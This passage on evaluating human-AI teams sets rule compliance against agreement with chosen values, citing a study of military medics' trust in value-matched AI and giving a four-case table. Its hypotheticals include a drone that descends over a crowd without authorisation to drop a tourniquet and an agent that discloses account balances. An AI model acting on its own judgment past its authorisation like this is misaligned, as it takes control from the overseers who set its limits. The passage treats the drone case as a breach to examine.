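In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, American participants in the same programme, tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The staff trusted an AI decision-maker more when its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 for a single preference and 0.23 for several, which explains about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a matched and an unmatched AI system, they chose the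 matched one 85 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation because a forced choice reveals even a slight preference.

McVay and colleagues also report that the assessments predicted what people did in virtual reality, such as the order in which they treated casualties. They do not give effect sizes, but the finding suggests that choices in dilemmas are a more promising way to learn people's values than the statements in the Dutch triage study.

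A person's willingness to delegate to an agent, or trust in it, does not show that the preference they share is ethical. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating some of the wounded before others. A medic who favours her own unit may gladly delegate to an agent that does the same. The team would score well against her values but could still be breaking the law.

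### The four combinations

A team can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Each decision falls into one of four groups, which need different responses:

| Complies with the rules | Matches the chosen values | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The bank employee deletes the wife's salary from the draft and kindly explains why she can't discuss the account | Praise the team |
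| Yes | No | The desk asks a widower for his dead wife's consent | Revise the rule |
| No | Yes | The drone descends to 40 m over a crowd without authorisation to drop a tourniquet to a bleeding woman | Examine the breach |
| No | No | An employee tells a friend how much his ex-wife has saved | Correct the team |

Praise gives other teams an example to follow, but the assessor should first check that the good result was not a coincidence. In the widower's case, the bank could require an employee to write the reply to any message that mentions a death. It could also speak to the employee who sent the letter, but it would be unfair to punish her under a rule that did not exist at the time.

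Reviewers can examine a breach without excusing it. If the leader could have answered a request within seconds, the drone should have asked, even though the woman needed help. If the leader was out of contact, the rule-writer might add an exception for medical emergencies, but should consider how often the drone would mistake a resting person for an injured one, because the exception would apply in those cases too. When the team has broken a rule and acted badly, the correction depends on the cause. An employee who gossips may face discipline, while an agent that discloses balances needs new settings.

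An assessor can't work out the size of the four groups from the two overall rates. If 80 of 100 decisions comply with the rules and 80 match the chosen values, the same 20 may have failed both measures, in which case the rules need no revision. Or 20 may have broken the rules and a different 20 clashed with the values, which leaves 60 that pass both. The assessor has to apply both measures to the same decisions to tell these cases apart.

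### Does the score only record agreement?

A match with the chosen values may show only that somebody agreed with the team. That is enough when the assessor uses the leader's values to test control, since the test is meant to measure agreement between the leader and the team. It is not enough for an organisation to call a team ethical or revise a rule, because a team can score highly by acting on its leader's prejudices.

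Asking more people helps, especially people with different interests. If the widower, the bank's staff and a group of other customers all object to the letter, the verdict no longer depends on one person's taste. But agreement doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right, because a majority can share a prejudice against the people a decision harms.

An assessor can also test whether people apply their values consistently. For example, the medic could judge two versions of the same case, one in which she treats her own unit's soldier first and one in which a medic from another unit leaves her soldier waiting. If she approves of the first and objects to the second, her answers reflect loyalty to her unit more than a principle she would accept when others apply it. The assessor doesn't need to share her values to use this test, but it can't expose every bad value because someone may apply a prejudice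 consistently.

The objection is therefore partly right. A values score can show that a decision troubled particular people, but not whether they were right to be troubled. The assessor should record these people's reasons along with their ratings, so that whoever has authority over the rule can judge those reasons. The bank would learn what to change from the widower's complaint, but not from a rating of −1.
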